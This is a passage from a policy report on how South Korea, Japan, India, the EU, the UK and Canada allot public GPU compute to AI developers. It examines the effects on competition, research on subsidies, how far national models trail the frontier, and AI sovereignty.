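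These tools address an obstacle for startups. A data center developer needs large, reliable customers before a bank will finance construction, and it would rather sign a rich foreign company than a startup that might fail. Sean Mullin, who helped design the compute strategy, described this to Scott as a chicken-and-egg problem. The government could combine the demand of many startups and guarantee their payments, so that together they could serve as an anchor tenant, as Cohere did alone. But if the startups fail or need less than they promised, taxpayers may have to pay for GPUs that nobody uses. India's plan to buy GPU time in advance carries a similar risk.

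### How a new developer could get 1,000 GPUs for six months

In the United Kingdom, a new developer would first have to persuade the Sovereign AI Unit to support it. The maximum of 1 million GPU-hours would keep 1,000 GPUs running for 42 days. It is unclear whether the June expansion also doubled the limit for each company, but even if it did, the developer would have less than half of the 4.4 million GPU-hours it needs.

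The startup could buy the missing 3.4 million GPU hours with money from an equity investment. At world prices, they would cost roughly £6.3 million to £7.5 million, within the unit's £10 million limit for an investment. The startup would have to win close to the maximum computing time and investment, spend most of the cash on GPUs, and either move its training run to a commercial cluster partway through or do two smaller runs. In its first announcement, the unit gave equity and computing time to different companies, so this combination is possible in theory but not the usual offer.

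A Canadian developer needs more money of its own. To qualify for the Access Fund, it must have revenue or have completed a Series A round, usually a startup's first large venture capital investment. It then has to find 1,000 linked GPUs, which may be difficult because "almost nobody has capacity available at any price," as Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab told Scott. According to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*, the current call accepts only health and life sciences companies, and applications are due on January 4, 2027. A developer of general models would have to wait for another call.

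If the developer did find the GPUs, using them for six months would cost about C$15 million to C$18 million at world prices. The fund counts only C$5 million of that and would reimburse at most C$4 million, so the developer would have to raise at least C$11 million elsewhere. A promising startup with little cash therefore has a better chance in the United Kingdom, while Canada's fund is more useful to a company that already has customers and has lower compute costs. The only other option in Canada is to negotiate a separate agreement like Cohere's, but a new developer could hardly promise a cloud company enough business to justify building a data center.

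## Effects on competition between developers

Governments attach very different terms to public GPUs. The table leaves out South Korea's National AI Computing Center, which has no users yet.

| Programme | Who owns the GPUs | Who selects | Largest allotment | Recipients | What the state gets | What happens to losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, foundation model contest | Cloud companies at first, now the state | MSIT, with outside experts and user tests | About 1,000 B200s for six months | 3 | Openly published models | They return their GPUs |
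| South Korea, government GPU pool | The state | NIPA | 128 B200s for a year (open calls) | 215 projects, including the contest | Fees from companies, published results from universities | Idle projects can lose their GPUs |
| South Korea, Frontier AI project (planned) | The chosen company | MSIT, with a Korea Development Bank review | About 10,000 Vera Rubins | 1 | Shares | Not decided |
| Japan, GENIAC | Cloud companies | METI and NEDO | No cap; the average subsidy is 625 million yen | 16 in the fourth cycle | Shared know-how | They learn why they lost |
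| Japan, national model project | Cloud companies, later Noetra | NEDO | About 27,500 Rubins (planned) | 1, with AIST | Rights to the main model | No other bidder is known |
| India | Data center companies | MeitY | 4,096 H100s for six months | 237 projects by July 2026 | From Sarvam, convertible debentures and open models | They can book smaller amounts |
| EU, Frontier AI Grand Challenge | EuroHPC and participating countries | The EU | About 8.2 million H100 hours | 1 | An open model | They can request up to 2.4 million hours elsewhere |
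| UK, Sovereign AI Unit | The state | The unit | 1 million GPU hours | 6 at first | In some cases, first refusal on later investments | They can request up to 20,000 hours elsewhere |
| Canada, award to Cohere | CoreWeave | Federal government | Up to C$240 million | 1 | Possible partial repayment | There was no contest |
| Canada, AI Compute Access Fund | Cloud companies | ISED | About C$3.4 million (first round) | 89 | Repayment in some cases | They wait for another call |

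The largest awards mostly go to a single recipient. India is the main exception, because Sarvam got its 4,096 GPUs from a programme that also serves hundreds of small users.

Supporters argue that public compute lets new firms into a market otherwise limited to companies that can afford a GPU cluster. Critics say it strengthens firms that are already large, makes officials choose which firms to favor, and subsidizes training that would have happened anyway. There is evidence for all four claims, and the effect on competition depends largely on whether the recipient already has its own GPUs.

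### Whether new developers can enter

Motif is the best evidence that public GPUs can create a new competitor. The first model it trained itself, released in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters, according to Kan and colleagues. About a year later, after five months with 768 public B200 GPUs, it released a model 120 times that size. The new model beat the best open models from Nvidia and from Thinking Machines, an American startup that had raised $2 billion.

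Few other newcomers have received enough GPUs to try this. The average project in the Korean pool's first call received 27 GPUs, and a British startup's million GPU hours would run 1,000 GPUs for only six weeks. Allotments of this size help companies that adapt existing models or build specialised ones.

Small GPU allotments mostly add competitors in AI services, a part of the market that was already easier to enter and already has many firms. In its contribution to the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, reports that global technology companies and Korean conglomerates are the main participants in infrastructure and model development, while many startups build services on other firms' models.

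A new developer also needs customers. After parliament passed the 2027 budget, people in industry and universities told 김 that the government should create early demand for Korean AI as well as pay for its development. Motif, which lost most of its points with users and experts, might have gained more from a few public contracts than from additional GPUs.

### Training that would have happened anyway

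Naver Cloud and Motif both lost their places in the contest, but only Motif had to look for new GPUs. Naver Cloud planned to build its next model with its own 4,000 B200s.

Kan and colleagues point out that SK Telecom, LG and Naver all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared. Public GPUs can help these companies train larger models or work faster, but the companies did not need them to start.

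| Developer | Resources apart from the public award | What public compute probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | $17 million from investors | Whether it could train a large model at all |
| Sarvam | $41 million from investors | The size of its models |
| LG AI Research | Earlier models of its own, but borrowed GPUs from the first stage | Size and speed |
| SK Telecom | Up to 1,536 of its own H200s for one run | Perhaps the size of its next model |
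| Cohere | Rented American infrastructure | Mainly where it trains |
| Naver Cloud | Thousands of its own GPUs | Very little |

A company that also rents out GPUs can use a public allotment to earn rental income. If SK Telecom trains on 1,000 borrowed B200s, it can rent 1,000 of its own to customers. At the ministry's valuation, that would bring in about 40 billion won over six months, before costs. There is no evidence that SK Telecom is doing this, and its allotment is about twice the 512 GPUs it planned to use for A.X K2, so the loan may well lead to a bigger model. MSIT could check whether finalists are renting out the GPUs they free up by asking each one how many of its own GPUs its model team used before and during the loan.

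The case for supporting firms without GPU clusters is much stronger than for supporting those that have them. Motif had not raised enough money to pay for its second-stage GPUs.

### Private GPUs in South Korea

In October 2025, NVIDIA announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The government's share is about a fifth.

| Buyer | Planned GPUs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Government | About 50,000 | Public computing for companies and researchers |
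| Samsung | Over 50,000 | Chip manufacturing, products and robots |
| SK Group | Over 50,000 | Chip research and production, cloud services, AI agents |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars and factories |
| Naver Cloud | Over 60,000 | Cloud services and models for particular industries |

These are plans, and they overstate how much private compute will go to language models. Samsung and Hyundai mainly want GPUs to improve their factories and products. Some of the GPUs for SK and Naver Cloud are RTX PRO 6000s, which lack the fast direct links that B200s use in large training runs.

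Equal public allotments of GPUs help startups more than large companies in relative terms, but they do little to close the gap in total compute. A thousand GPUs would be 2% of SK Group's planned total, while the 768 allotted to Motif were nearly all it had.

The gap may grow much wider. In July 2026, South Korea announced a $919 billion data center plan with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, according to Kan and colleagues. Of that capacity, SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts, the energy and retail conglomerate GS Group 2.4 gigawatts, and Naver 1 gigawatt. SK would build another 10 gigawatts by 2035. The capacity planned for 2029 is 210 times the 40 megawatts planned for the public-private center in Haenam.

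Kan and his co-authors expect companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to buy much of this capacity, so it won't all support Korean models. But a Korean startup that wants a large cluster in 2029 may have to rent it from SK or Naver, which also develop models. Public GPUs could give it another option, though this works less well when the same companies run them for the government.

### Where the rules favour size

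Eligibility rules help small firms in some programmes. Large companies can't apply to the Korean pool's open calls, and Canada's Access Fund accepts only companies with fewer than 500 employees. However, these programmes offer fairly small allotments, and the EU's largest award excluded developers without experience of very large models.

A matching rule can favour large firms even when everyone pays the same percentage. Motif's second-stage GPUs were worth roughly $19 million. Under GENIAC's terms for small companies, it would have had to pay a third of that, about $6 million, which is 37% of all the money it had raised. At the 60% that Indian users normally pay, it would have owed about $11 million, or 67% of the money it had raised. The equal match that South Korea may require for its Frontier AI project would be far beyond the means of any startup without rich partners.

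Scoring business plans also rewards firms that already have customers. Korea's experts could award 15 points for a team's effect on the wider industry, and GENIAC gives extra points for testing a model with a user company. Governments have good reason to ask whether anyone will use a model they fund, but a startup often has few customers because it still needs the GPUs to build a good model.

Large firms with customers can also win programmes to deploy models. In August 2026, MSIT chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT for "AI for All", a public service with a chatbot and agents based on Korean models. The proposed 2027 budget of 250 billion won would be enough to serve about 10 million people a day, including the rent for about 2,000 B200s, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Kakao and KT had failed to enter the foundation model contest. Startups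 may still supply some of the models, but the large firms will deal directly with users.

Supplying GPUs to the state is an even clearer advantage. Naver Cloud rented GPUs to the state for its rivals in the contest, won part of both national GPU purchases and owns 26.1% of the company building the Haenam center. The 2025 purchase left it with 760 H200s for its own use. That is almost as many GPUs as Motif borrowed, though Motif's were B200s, which have more than twice the peak speed. Only companies with data centers can get GPUs this way, and Naver Cloud kept this business when it lost its place in the contest.

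Losing support midway hurts startups most, because a large firm can move its engineers to another cluster. According to 안, when MSIT dropped Motif, Vice Minister Ryu said that special help for one company would be inappropriate but that Motif could apply to other programmes. The largest allotment in the pool's open calls is 128 B200s, a sixth of what Motif had lost.

A gradual exit would be cheap by comparison. MSIT could have let Motif keep 256 B200s for three months, which would have given the company time to find investors and finish the post-training its model needed. Three months' use of those GPUs would have been worth about 5 billion won, or 4% of what the ministry planned to spend on the three finalists. The real cost would probably have been even lower, because nearly half of the pool's capacity was idle.

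Even the developers still in the contest can't rely on its original terms. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. The government has since confirmed the evaluation, but not all of the support it promised the two winners for 2027. SK Telecom can plan around that uncertainty more easily than Upstage.

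### Officials as judges

Any programme that offers a large allotment must choose which developers receive it, but the losses from a bad choice vary. Canada loses about C$1.3 million on average if one of its 89 subsidised companies fails, while Japan could lose several hundred billion yen and several years if Noetra fails.

South Korea's officials can compare finished models before they narrow the field, but they still have to decide how to judge them. According to 안, Ryu said in August that each of the three parts of the evaluation had a different winner. The final ranking therefore depended on how many points the ministry gave each part, and Motif's narrow defeat shows how much this weighting can matter.

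Private investors also choose winners and make mistakes, but they risk their own money, and a startup that one investor rejects can ask another. A developer that needs 1,000 public GPUs usually has only one agency to ask.

The state may also compete with developers it chose earlier. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said companies and public bodies would probably prefer a successful frontier model to the contest's models. If he is right, the two contest winners could lose customers to a company the state partly owns. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University suggested that the government consider improving existing models and avoid paying for the same datasets twice. Improving existing models would protect more of the earlier investment but favour the current contestants over outsiders.

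### What research on subsidies found

*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) examines a similar choice in Chinese manufacturing. It compares firms' productivity when the state spreads its support across a sector with their productivity when it concentrates support on a few companies.

One argument starts with two leading firms that can avoid competing by making different products. If the state supports every firm in the more promising sector, both have a reason to enter it, and they then have to innovate to get ahead of each other. A tax break for only one of them doesn't have this effect. South Korea's contest resembles sector-wide support, since several teams work on the same task with similar support, while the Frontier AI project resembles the tax break for one firm.

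The data cover medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, with about 1.5 million yearly records. The main analysis leaves out firms with foreign owners or a state majority. The researchers measured how widely the state spread subsidies within each industry and city:

dispersion = 1 − the sum of each firm's squared share of the subsidies

Dispersion is 0 with one recipient, 0.67 with three equal recipients and 0.94 with 16. The researchers left out each firm's own subsidy so that a state's preference for successful firms wouldn't distort the result. They then compared the same firms over time, using a measure of productivity that adjusts output for labour, capital and materials.

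Spreading subsidies evenly across firms, rather than giving them all to one, was associated with productivity 3.9 percentage points higher. For tax breaks the difference was 8.6 to 10.3 points, and for cheap loans it was 5.7 to 8.5. The effect of spreading subsidies roughly tripled when the researchers gave more weight to support for younger firms, and shrank slightly when they gave more weight to larger firms.

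The study also found that firms in more competitive sectors were generally more productive, up to a point. The estimated effect of aiming subsidies at those sectors was positive but not statistically significant, so the evidence for doing so is weaker than the abstract suggests. The effect of aiming tariffs at them was negative in most estimates.

The main finding applies better to small GPU allotments than to large ones. Splitting the GPUs equally among three developers instead of giving them all to one would raise productivity by about 2.6 points (0.67 × 3.9), which is far too little to make up for leaving each developer with a third of the compute for its largest training run. A third of a cluster may be too small to train the model a government wants, whereas a factory can usually do something useful with a third of a subsidy. Spreading GPUs does much less harm when the users adapt models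 or run experiments, as most of the pool's users do.

Korean developers already compete with American and Chinese models, so another domestic rival may not push them much harder. But developers can differ in efficiency by far more than a few per cent. Kan and colleagues note that the two startups in the contest's second stage clearly outperformed the conglomerates' teams on benchmarks, using models less than half the size. Officials can't tell in advance which team will be unusually good, and this is a better reason to support several than the pressure of domestic rivalry. It favours spreading GPUs early and concentrating them later, which is how the contest was supposed to work.

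Other research is less encouraging about subsidies in general. *Picking Winners?*, by Branstetter, Li and Ren, examined direct cash subsidies to Chinese companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018 (Marginal Revolution, *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy*, 2023). It found that less productive firms tended to receive the money and then fell further behind (Marginal Revolution, *Chinese Industrial Policy is Failing*, 2022). Subsidies for research and innovation did no better than those for equipment.

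The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Spreading subsidies widely may work better than concentrating them even if the average subsidy does little good. The studies also cover different firms and years, and neither is an experiment. But the second suggests that officials often choose badly even when they have years of accounts to look at, which is a warning for countries that plan to put most of their money into one company.

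### What competition authorities say

Competition authorities have paid more attention to private control of compute than to government allocation of it. An OECD report found that developers had repeatedly overtaken one another in model quality, while compute, data and skills remained concentrated. If that is right, a government that wants more competition has good reason to start with compute.

In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, written for a December 2025 meeting of competition officials, Jackson and Hogg (2025) cite a finding by France's competition authority that access to public supercomputers could lower barriers to entry. Such access can also protect developers from a dominant supplier that overcharges them or refuses to serve them. But Jackson and Hogg warn that badly designed partnerships may entrench established firms, and that governments may unintentionally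 favour national champions.

Competitors that hold minority stakes in the same company may exchange information or coordinate through its governance, even if their stakes give them no control. Noetra and the Haenam center both have several AI developers among their shareholders, and a Frontier AI consortium could too. Governments could reduce the risk by preventing shareholders' staff from seeing information about other developers' training plans.

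In its 2024 report on generative AI, the Korea Fair Trade Commission called advanced chips and computing resources "de facto essential inputs". In theory, a powerful supplier could harm competition by controlling the price, quantity or terms of these inputs. The regulator stressed the need to watch GPU sales and allocation closely, mainly because so many buyers depend on Nvidia. It also expects large firms that own several parts of the supply chain to have an advantage over startups.

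The same reasoning applies when MSIT lends GPUs through a developer's rival. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud controlled how well the other contestants' GPUs ran, though not how many they received. The KFTC could examine such arrangements and advise the ministry on them. The European Commission can go further and block state aid that distorts competition.

In May 2026, the KFTC began another study, this time of AI services for consumers, surveying 29 developers and 17 companies that build AI into their products. Lee (2026) reports that the KFTC is asking about market structure and experiences of unfair trading. The regulator also planned consumer surveys and interviews, and aimed to publish its findings by the end of the year, according to BKL's *KFTC LAUNCHES A FACT-FINDING SURVEY ON AI SERVICES MARKET* (2026). Because the study is about services, it may not cover GPU allotments directly, but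 developers that have rented GPUs from a competitor could use it to describe how that competitor treated them.

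## Effects on national capability

By December 2026, public GPU allotments had helped developers build several competent models, but none close to the best American ones. Motif 3, the strongest open model from outside China when Motif released it, probably came nearest.

### How far the models are from the frontier

Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times since South Korea used it in August 2026, so scores from August and December don't measure quite the same thing. Its co-founder George Cameron said the company keeps changing the tests because the abilities of AI models keep changing (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). The table's first column of scores predates the September 4 revision. The second column uses version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27, and its December scores come from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).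 A dash marks a score that these sources don't report.

| Model | Developer | August to early September | Version 5, October to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | – | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 61 | 57 |
| MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax, China | – | 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | Zhipu, China | – | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, China | – | 32 |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 47 | – |
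| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | – |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | – |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | – |

On the older index, Motif 3 was 14 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which ranked below a model from Meta. Kan and colleagues write that a gap of ten points or more has almost always meant a step change in ability. They use this rule to argue that Motif should not have come last in Korea, but by the same rule, Motif is also more than one step behind the American leaders.

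The gap would probably be wider on version 5. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 20% before September, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 in September, according to Artificial Analysis, and 57 on version 5, while GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32. Motif 3's score may fall less, but MiniMax-M4, which scored 47 in December, is almost certainly more capable than Motif 3, which scored 47 in August.

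A model with a low total score can still be strong in one area. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on one of the nine tests in version 5, which involves working in a computer terminal, and beat every American model. It scored only 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A national developer with few GPUs might likewise lead in one field while remaining well behind overall.

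Government-backed models trained from scratch all "lag far behind the frontier", according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some of the smaller models are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

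### Public allotments and private clusters

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equivalent to about 1.8 million B300s, according to a report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that Huxiu cites. That is five times as much as ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. The table converts the largest public allotments to B300s using the 16-bit arithmetic speeds assumed earlier for each chip. The report may have used a different conversion, so the comparison is rough.

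| Developer | GPUs | B300 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | All the company controls | 1,800,000 |
| ByteDance Seed | All the team controls | 360,000 |
| DeepSeek | All the company controls | Under 50,000 |
| Noetra, from June 2028 | 27,500 Rubins (planned) | 49,000 |
| Korea's Frontier AI project | 10,000 Vera Rubins (planned) | 18,000 |
| Sarvam, 2025 | 4,096 H100s for six months | 1,800 |
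| Each Korean contest finalist | 1,000 B200s for six months | 1,000 |
| EUROPA | About 940 H100 equivalents for a year | 400 |

The American totals include GPUs that serve customers and run experiments, whereas governments usually allot GPUs for development alone. Even if OpenAI used only a tenth of its computing power for one training run, that run would have 180 times as much as a Korean finalist has.

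DeepSeek is a more realistic comparison for a national programme. In October, one of its models shared first place among models with downloadable weights, although it was 26 points behind the overall leader. Noetra's planned cluster would have about as much compute as DeepSeek has today, and Korea's Frontier AI project would have more than a third as much. Both projects could plausibly produce an open model that is good by 2026 standards. But Noetra's cluster opens in 2028, and Korea's developer may not get its chips much sooner.

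### How much compute is enough

Kan and colleagues conclude from Motif 3, which took about $15 million of compute, that a model close to the best open ones is well within the budget of "every major nation state". According to 안, Vice Minister Ryu told reporters in October that 1,000 GPUs per company were too few to keep up with frontier models. Motif built its model with 768. Ryu's statement and the conclusion by Kan and colleagues can both be true, because they cover different costs and refer to different targets.

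| Cost | Kan and colleagues' $15 million | Korea's Frontier AI budget ($3.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Included | Included |
| Experiments | Included | Included |
| GPUs | At rental prices, for the months of use | Bought outright |
| Data | Left out | 800 billion won |
| Staff | Left out | 25 billion won to support researchers |
| Serving users | Left out | No separate item |

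Adding the missing development costs only slightly weakens Kan and colleagues' argument. The state gave Motif 1.75 billion won ($1.3 million) for its own datasets. If its 31 employees cost an average of $150,000 a year, five months of work would add about $2 million. The ministry budgeted 30 billion won (about $22 million) to buy data for all the teams to share. Even if Motif had paid for all of that data itself, the total, including the costs already counted, would be around $40 million, just over 1% of the Frontier AI budget.

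The cost of serving users is a much larger omission. Korea's planned "AI for All" service has a proposed 2027 budget of about $187 million, more than 12 times the compute cost of Motif 3. A country must also plan for this cost if it wants its citizens to use a national model, but may not need to if the model is only for a few ministries.

One low-cost success doesn't mean that the same money will reliably buy another. The other three Korean teams in the same evaluation scored only 31 to 37, so a government that paid for the compute of one of the four teams at random would have had a three in four chance of getting a weaker model than Motif 3. The $15 million also leaves out what Motif's engineers had learned from earlier models and from years of work on GPU clusters at its parent company, Moreh.

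The two sides disagree most about what kind of model to aim for. Kan and colleagues want countries to have a strong model that they can train, change and run themselves, in case American companies or the American government restrict access to the best models. For this purpose, a model somewhat behind the frontier is much better than none. Ryu wants a model nearly as good as the best Chinese ones, which he thinks would solve a great many problems.

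Ryu's target, the Chinese level, has fallen behind the frontier. On December 8, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the index, and the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader. The gap had been 12 points in late October and four in January, although the January figure comes from an older version of the index. Korea might therefore still be a long way from the frontier if it reached the Chinese level.

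Staying a fixed distance behind the frontier also gets more expensive over time. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a developer that wanted to keep Motif 3's share of it would see its costs rise from $15 million to $375 million after two years and $1.9 billion after three. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce these sums, perhaps by a lot. Kan and colleagues are therefore probably right about what a large state can afford once, but Ryu makes the stronger case about what keeping up requires.

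### Public compute in the United States and China

The leading American developers train mostly on compute that private companies own and pay for. Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers, is also funded mainly by companies and investors, although the British think tank Chatham House treats it as part of American security strategy. The government's largest contribution to these developers' lead may be its limits on chip exports to rivals.

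The closest American equivalent to a Korean or European allocation programme is the National AI Research Resource, which serves researchers and teachers. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that combines time on federal supercomputers with computing credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full programme, about 7% of the $35 billion cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. The programme can help university labs study AI models or train small ones, but frontier companies don't need it.

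In China the state has a larger role, though mostly it owns data centers and rents them out. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates the country's data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. State-owned telecoms carriers own about a third of China's capacity. The national "Eastern Data, Western Compute" policy encourages companies to build inland, and state power companies are spending heavily on the grid. Partly for this reason, Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year.

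The main Chinese developers nevertheless pay for their own computing. ByteDance uses about a fifth of the country's computing capacity and rents nearly all of what it uses. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier and nearly six times Korea's entire Frontier AI budget. All three spent more cash than they brought in.

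Chinese cities, including Shanghai, have also issued compute vouchers, which work much like Japan's GENIAC and pay part of a company's bill for rented computing time. The vouchers make GPUs cheaper for startups but don't give them access to chips that American export rules keep out of the country.

Everlyn and colleagues find that China has both high data center vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity. Chinese companies built many of the older data centers for large numbers of small customers, and these facilities don't suit a developer that wants thousands of GPUs in one place. The vacancy rate is good evidence that China built too much of the wrong kind of space, but it provides little evidence of how heavily Chinese developers use the chips they have. They evidently want more, since they also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud companies.

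Neither country's experience suggests that free GPU hours created its leading developers. But both had companies rich enough to buy or rent large clusters, and most countries in the CNAS index have no such companies.

### What the Sovereign AI Index measures

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project if the government has contributed to it materially, tied it to a national interest, and invested substantially in AI infrastructure, a model or data. The minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Where a budget is secret, CNAS judges from signs such as the amount of hardware. The index excludes the United States and China, projects from before December 2022, and contracts that only buy ordinary access to a commercial model.

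The August 2026 update lists 185 projects in 67 countries, although the accompanying article gives the number of projects as 184. Forty percent of the countries have only one project. The project count is a better measure of how many governments have started something than of what they can build, because a $2 million cluster and a national effort like Noetra each count as one project.

Spending is far more geographically concentrated than projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the disclosed total, according to CNAS. But that total combines announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. Japan's figure may therefore include funding that Noetra will receive only if it passes its reviews, while the figure for a smaller country with a finished supercomputer includes only what it paid.

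More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies GPUs for about 49 of the infrastructure projects (45%). The true share is probably higher, because some governments have not said which chips they will use.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but this may not reflect growing independence. CNAS counts a company as a partner whenever a project depends on its technology, even without a formal agreement, and almost any large AI cluster outside China contains American-designed chips. Many of the projects with no disclosed partner have therefore presumably not chosen their hardware yet or not published the choice.

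National AI projects also depend on foreign models. Most of the projects that name a base model adapted a foreign one, and 14 of those 25 used Meta's Llama. About 40% of all model projects now train from scratch, the highest share so far. Almost no projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in five countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have since built on Alibaba's Qwen.

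### What a state controls when its chips are foreign

The case for a national model is mostly about control, because such a model is hard to justify on quality or price for ordinary uses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08. Even if Korean models reached the level of Chinese ones, many companies would still do better to rent an American model.

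Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a matter of degree, in which a country gains capacity to make independent decisions about AI without being completely self-sufficient. Georgetown University's CSET similarly recommends that policymakers think in terms of "partial sovereignty", since every country combines domestic and foreign technology. By this standard, a state with a cluster of Nvidia GPUs on its own territory is more sovereign because it can decide who uses them, keep sensitive data in the country, and continue to run a model after a foreign company withdraws its own.

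Governments and developers can cut off access to AI models. Kan and colleagues point out that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and delayed two OpenAI models. They think the two companies may eventually stop selling outside access to their best models. Open weights offer some protection, because nobody can take back a file that a user has downloaded. But a developer can keep its next model closed or tighten the licence. Businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn more than $20 million a year already have to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

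Owning GPUs mainly gives a country time if foreign suppliers cut it off. Users who rely on a model hosted by a foreign company lose it as soon as the company ends their access. If the United States stopped selling chips to Korea, Korean developers could still train and serve models on the GPUs already there. Their position would get worse each year, though, because frontier models would keep needing more compute.

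CNAS writes that national data centers shift dependence from American clouds to American hardware. The shift still has some value because a chip supplier has less influence over daily use than a company that operates the machines. Using AMD chips, as Finland's LUMI-AI will, reduces dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States.

Kan and colleagues judge the South Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI to be clearly behind Nvidia and AMD in software and in the number of chips in use. They argue that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but that money alone doesn't guarantee access to the newest chips. Korea does have some bargaining power, because Nvidia depends on the Korean company SK Hynix for memory.

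Nvidia also has its own reasons to sell to governments. Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of new computing capacity, which could leave Nvidia with only a handful of large customers, most of which are designing their own chips. Governments would give Nvidia more buyers, so it is unlikely to refuse them for commercial reasons, though an American export ban could still block sales. The same need for customers gives Nvidia a reason to encourage governments to buy large clusters, whether or not they have developers who can use them.

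### Conditions attached to allotments

Governments attach conditions to GPUs partly to make sure that the country gains an ability it can keep. The table covers the main ones.

| Condition | Where it applies | Evidence of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Korea's contest | MSIT disqualified Naver Cloud |
| Open weights | Korea's contest; the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge; Sarvam, by its own promise | All four Korean teams released their models in July 2026; EUROPA's is due in 2027 |
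| Domestic ownership or control | The EU challenge; Canada's higher subsidy rate | Checked at entry or when a company claims money |
| Use and reporting | Korea's GPU pool, GENIAC, EuroHPC | Korea set a numerical limit only in November 2026 |
| Safety | Part of a Korean benchmark; compliance with the AI Act in the EU challenge | No known loss of GPUs |

South Korea has enforced its requirement to train models from scratch more strictly than any other condition. The rule builds skills, but it is an expensive way to get a useful product, and most governments in the CNAS index accept adapted models. A ministry has good reason to forbid open base models if it worries about losing access to foreign models, but little reason if it wants a medical assistant within a year.

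Open weights spread the benefits of public compute beyond the developer. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it commercially. The Korean contest makes a requirement to publish weights easy to enforce, because a team that refused would risk its next allotment. The EU has less leverage over EUROPA, which will have used most or all of its computing time before it has to release anything. Japan's funding agency will own the rights to the main model, so Japan won't have to rely only on Noetra's promise.

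Publishing a model's weights also makes strict ownership rules less useful. If a foreign investor can download the model, a ban on foreign shareholders does little to keep the model in the country. Such a ban could still protect unpublished methods, or stop a foreign owner from moving the engineers abroad.

Safety conditions are the weakest of the conditions attached to public compute. Safety was one of several subjects in a Korean benchmark worth 15 points out of 100, so a team could do badly on safety and make up the points elsewhere. EUROPA has to comply with the AI Act, but so would any developer that offered a similar model in the EU without receiving public compute. None of the large programmes appears to require a developer to pass a separate safety test before it receives more GPUs. Korea could easily add such a test to its six-monthly evaluations.
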